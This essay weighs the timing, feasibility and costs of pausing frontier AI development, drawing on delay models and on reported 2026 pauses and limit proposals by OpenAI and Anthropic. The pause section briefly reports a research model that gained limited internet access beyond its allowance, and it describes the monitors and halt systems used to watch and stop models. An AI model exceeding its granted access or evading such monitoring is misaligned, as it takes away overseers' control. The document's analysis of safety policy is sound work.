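If takeoff is fast, a month of delay late in AI development is worth more than five times as much as an early one, but if takeoff lasts a decade, the timing hardly matters. The timing also makes little difference to conceptual work that must be done in sequence and that only people can do, because that work gains one month either way. If AI can speed up the work, a late month is again worth more.

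Grace mentions the argument that anyone who can delay AI development for only a limited time should save that delay for later. But a late delay is harder to get, because companies would be holding back their most valuable product, perhaps with rivals close behind. It can also be more dangerous. In Gan's model, a pause that starts late in takeoff raises the risk of catastrophe.

An early delay may also affect how much delay is possible later. Grace thinks a year's delay might give public opinion and geopolitics enough time to change that further delay becomes possible. If an early year's delay has a one in five chance of leading to another five years, it adds two years of delay on average. Bostrom warns that an early pause that seems pointless could instead make people refuse a later one. Nobody has good evidence on which effect is larger.

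The best plan is probably to start early on negotiating an agreement and developing ways to verify it, and to save most of the delay for when near-AGI systems exist. Anyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 has to do both at once.

### What developers did with their pauses

On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development of its Astra model until it had the right safeguards, because it couldn't rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, citing both Astra and the July break-in at Hugging Face.

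During those two weeks, staff strengthened the environments in which models train, tested them with simulated attacks and extended monitoring to more of the company's work. Simple detectors now check a model's internal activity as it generates each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. If the system reports a likely serious breach and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models themselves. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it looked for better evidence of alignment in smaller runs.

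A second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of the most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, explains that a research model had gained limited internet access. Frontier training now has no live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

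These pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and most of the improvements OpenAI reported were in security and monitoring. This is good evidence that a company can use a short pause to improve its safeguards, but little evidence that a longer one would solve the harder parts of alignment, such as finding out what a system would do when nobody is watching.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was postponing work on its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No particular incident prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), which also reports the length of the delay and the reasons for it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to alignment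 and other projects. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

Moving staff matters because capabilities research can continue while a training run is paused. By Genewein and colleagues' figures, effective computing power grows about elevenfold a year, with better algorithms alone contributing a factor of three. If a one-year pause stops new chips and large training runs but not work on algorithms, developers can use the better algorithms as soon as it ends, so the pause delays AGI by only about six and a half months. If developers also keep buying chips, the hardware overhang cancels most of the remaining delay.

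A pause also has to leave safety researchers with access to the strongest existing models. Otherwise, a month gained late in development is no more useful to them than an early one. OpenAI's September pause stopped evaluations as well as training. In August, many of its projects had to wait until staff could move them to more secure systems, although the company moved safety and alignment work first. Developers also need to decide in advance what evidence would let them resume, or commercial pressure will probably determine when they do.

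### Proposals for limits

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested defining shared limits on AI models by their perplexity, which is the exponential of pretraining loss, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

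Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be or how a company would pass the check.

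Altman and Brockman argue that a company that holds back alone can lose ground, but that under shared rules each company would know what its rivals have to do. In the racing game, such rules would raise q, the chance that the rival holds back.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with the company's own loss figures. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports his objection that each company measures loss on its own private code, so nobody can compare the results. Models with nearly the same loss can also differ a lot in capability. GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 respectively on Anthropic's internal capability index. Kaplan warned that if companies limited only pretraining, they would do more reinforcement learning instead, which might be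 more dangerous.

An outside evaluator could make companies' perplexity scores comparable by testing every model on the same unseen text. This would not solve the problem o1 raises, so any limit would also need to cover broader tests of ability. OpenAI proposes using other tests alongside perplexity, which answers part of Kaplan's objection.

The time gained also depends on how far apart the limits are. Since February, OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year. At that rate, a company would reach limits set 0.02 apart about every seven weeks, compared with every 11 months at the earlier rate. Agreed limits therefore provide extra time only if the checks take longer than the company takes to get from one limit to the next.

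Other people want governments to act. Paul Christiano called for a pause in November. *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's plan for a delay until 2040, relies on an international agreement and would allow only about half the time needed for Soares's 25-year chains. Ortutay reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law that blocks models from passing certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

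In the US Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage. Even if Congress had passed it in early December 2026, those measures would not apply until June 2028, which would be too late if TED-AI arrives in 2027.

### The case against slowing down

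Amodei supports slowing down but calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In the essay that Ortutay quotes, he argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits and that people can build it safely.

Delay would postpone those benefits, and Bostrom's model includes the people who would die waiting for them. Grace suggests that narrower AI systems could provide some of the medical progress without AGI. The loss is also small if the delay is short. At the death rate Bostrom uses, about 0.3% of the people alive today would die during a six-week delay. Even if AI would otherwise have saved all of them, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered extinction risk by 0.3 percentage points.

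Rivals who don't stop are a more serious problem. Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay uses up half of a three-month lead, so Anthropic could not repeat it many times alone. If all the American companies slowed down together, they could gain at most 6 to 12 months before Chinese developers caught up, or a little more if those developers depend on American ideas. A longer delay would need China's agreement. Grace points out that if China is the only reason the United States won't slow down, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both countries slow down.

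Such an agreement would need verification. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think inspectors could monitor large computing clusters fairly easily, but better algorithms may let developers use smaller ones. Inspections can also reveal secrets a country wants to protect. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's November essays included outside checks, while Kaplan's post suggested placing evaluators inside the companies.

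Only severe penalties can offset weak verification. In the prisoner's dilemma, if its rival holds back, a country gains 1 more by racing than by holding back too. To deter it from racing, the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty must be greater than 1. If inspectors would detect only a quarter of violations, the penalty must be greater than 4, the country's entire payoff from racing alone. Economic sanctions would probably not be enough to deter a country that expected to gain a decisive advantage.

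Slowing AI development could also slow alignment research, since some of it depends on frontier models, and slowing both equally gains nothing. This is a good argument against stopping while models are too weak to study usefully. The argument is much weaker once near-AGI systems exist, because researchers could use the extra time to study them and work with them.

Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, predicted that attempts to slow AI through regulation would fail and turn AI researchers against the safety community. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic now call for limits themselves, which counts against the prediction that researchers would turn hostile. Byrnes may still be right that regulation will fail, since the SAFE AI Act is only a draft.

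Grace was not worried about regulators misunderstanding AI, because she thought even clumsy rules usually slow development. Kaplan's warning is a good reason to doubt this, since a rule that limits only pretraining could push companies towards a more dangerous way of building the same systems.
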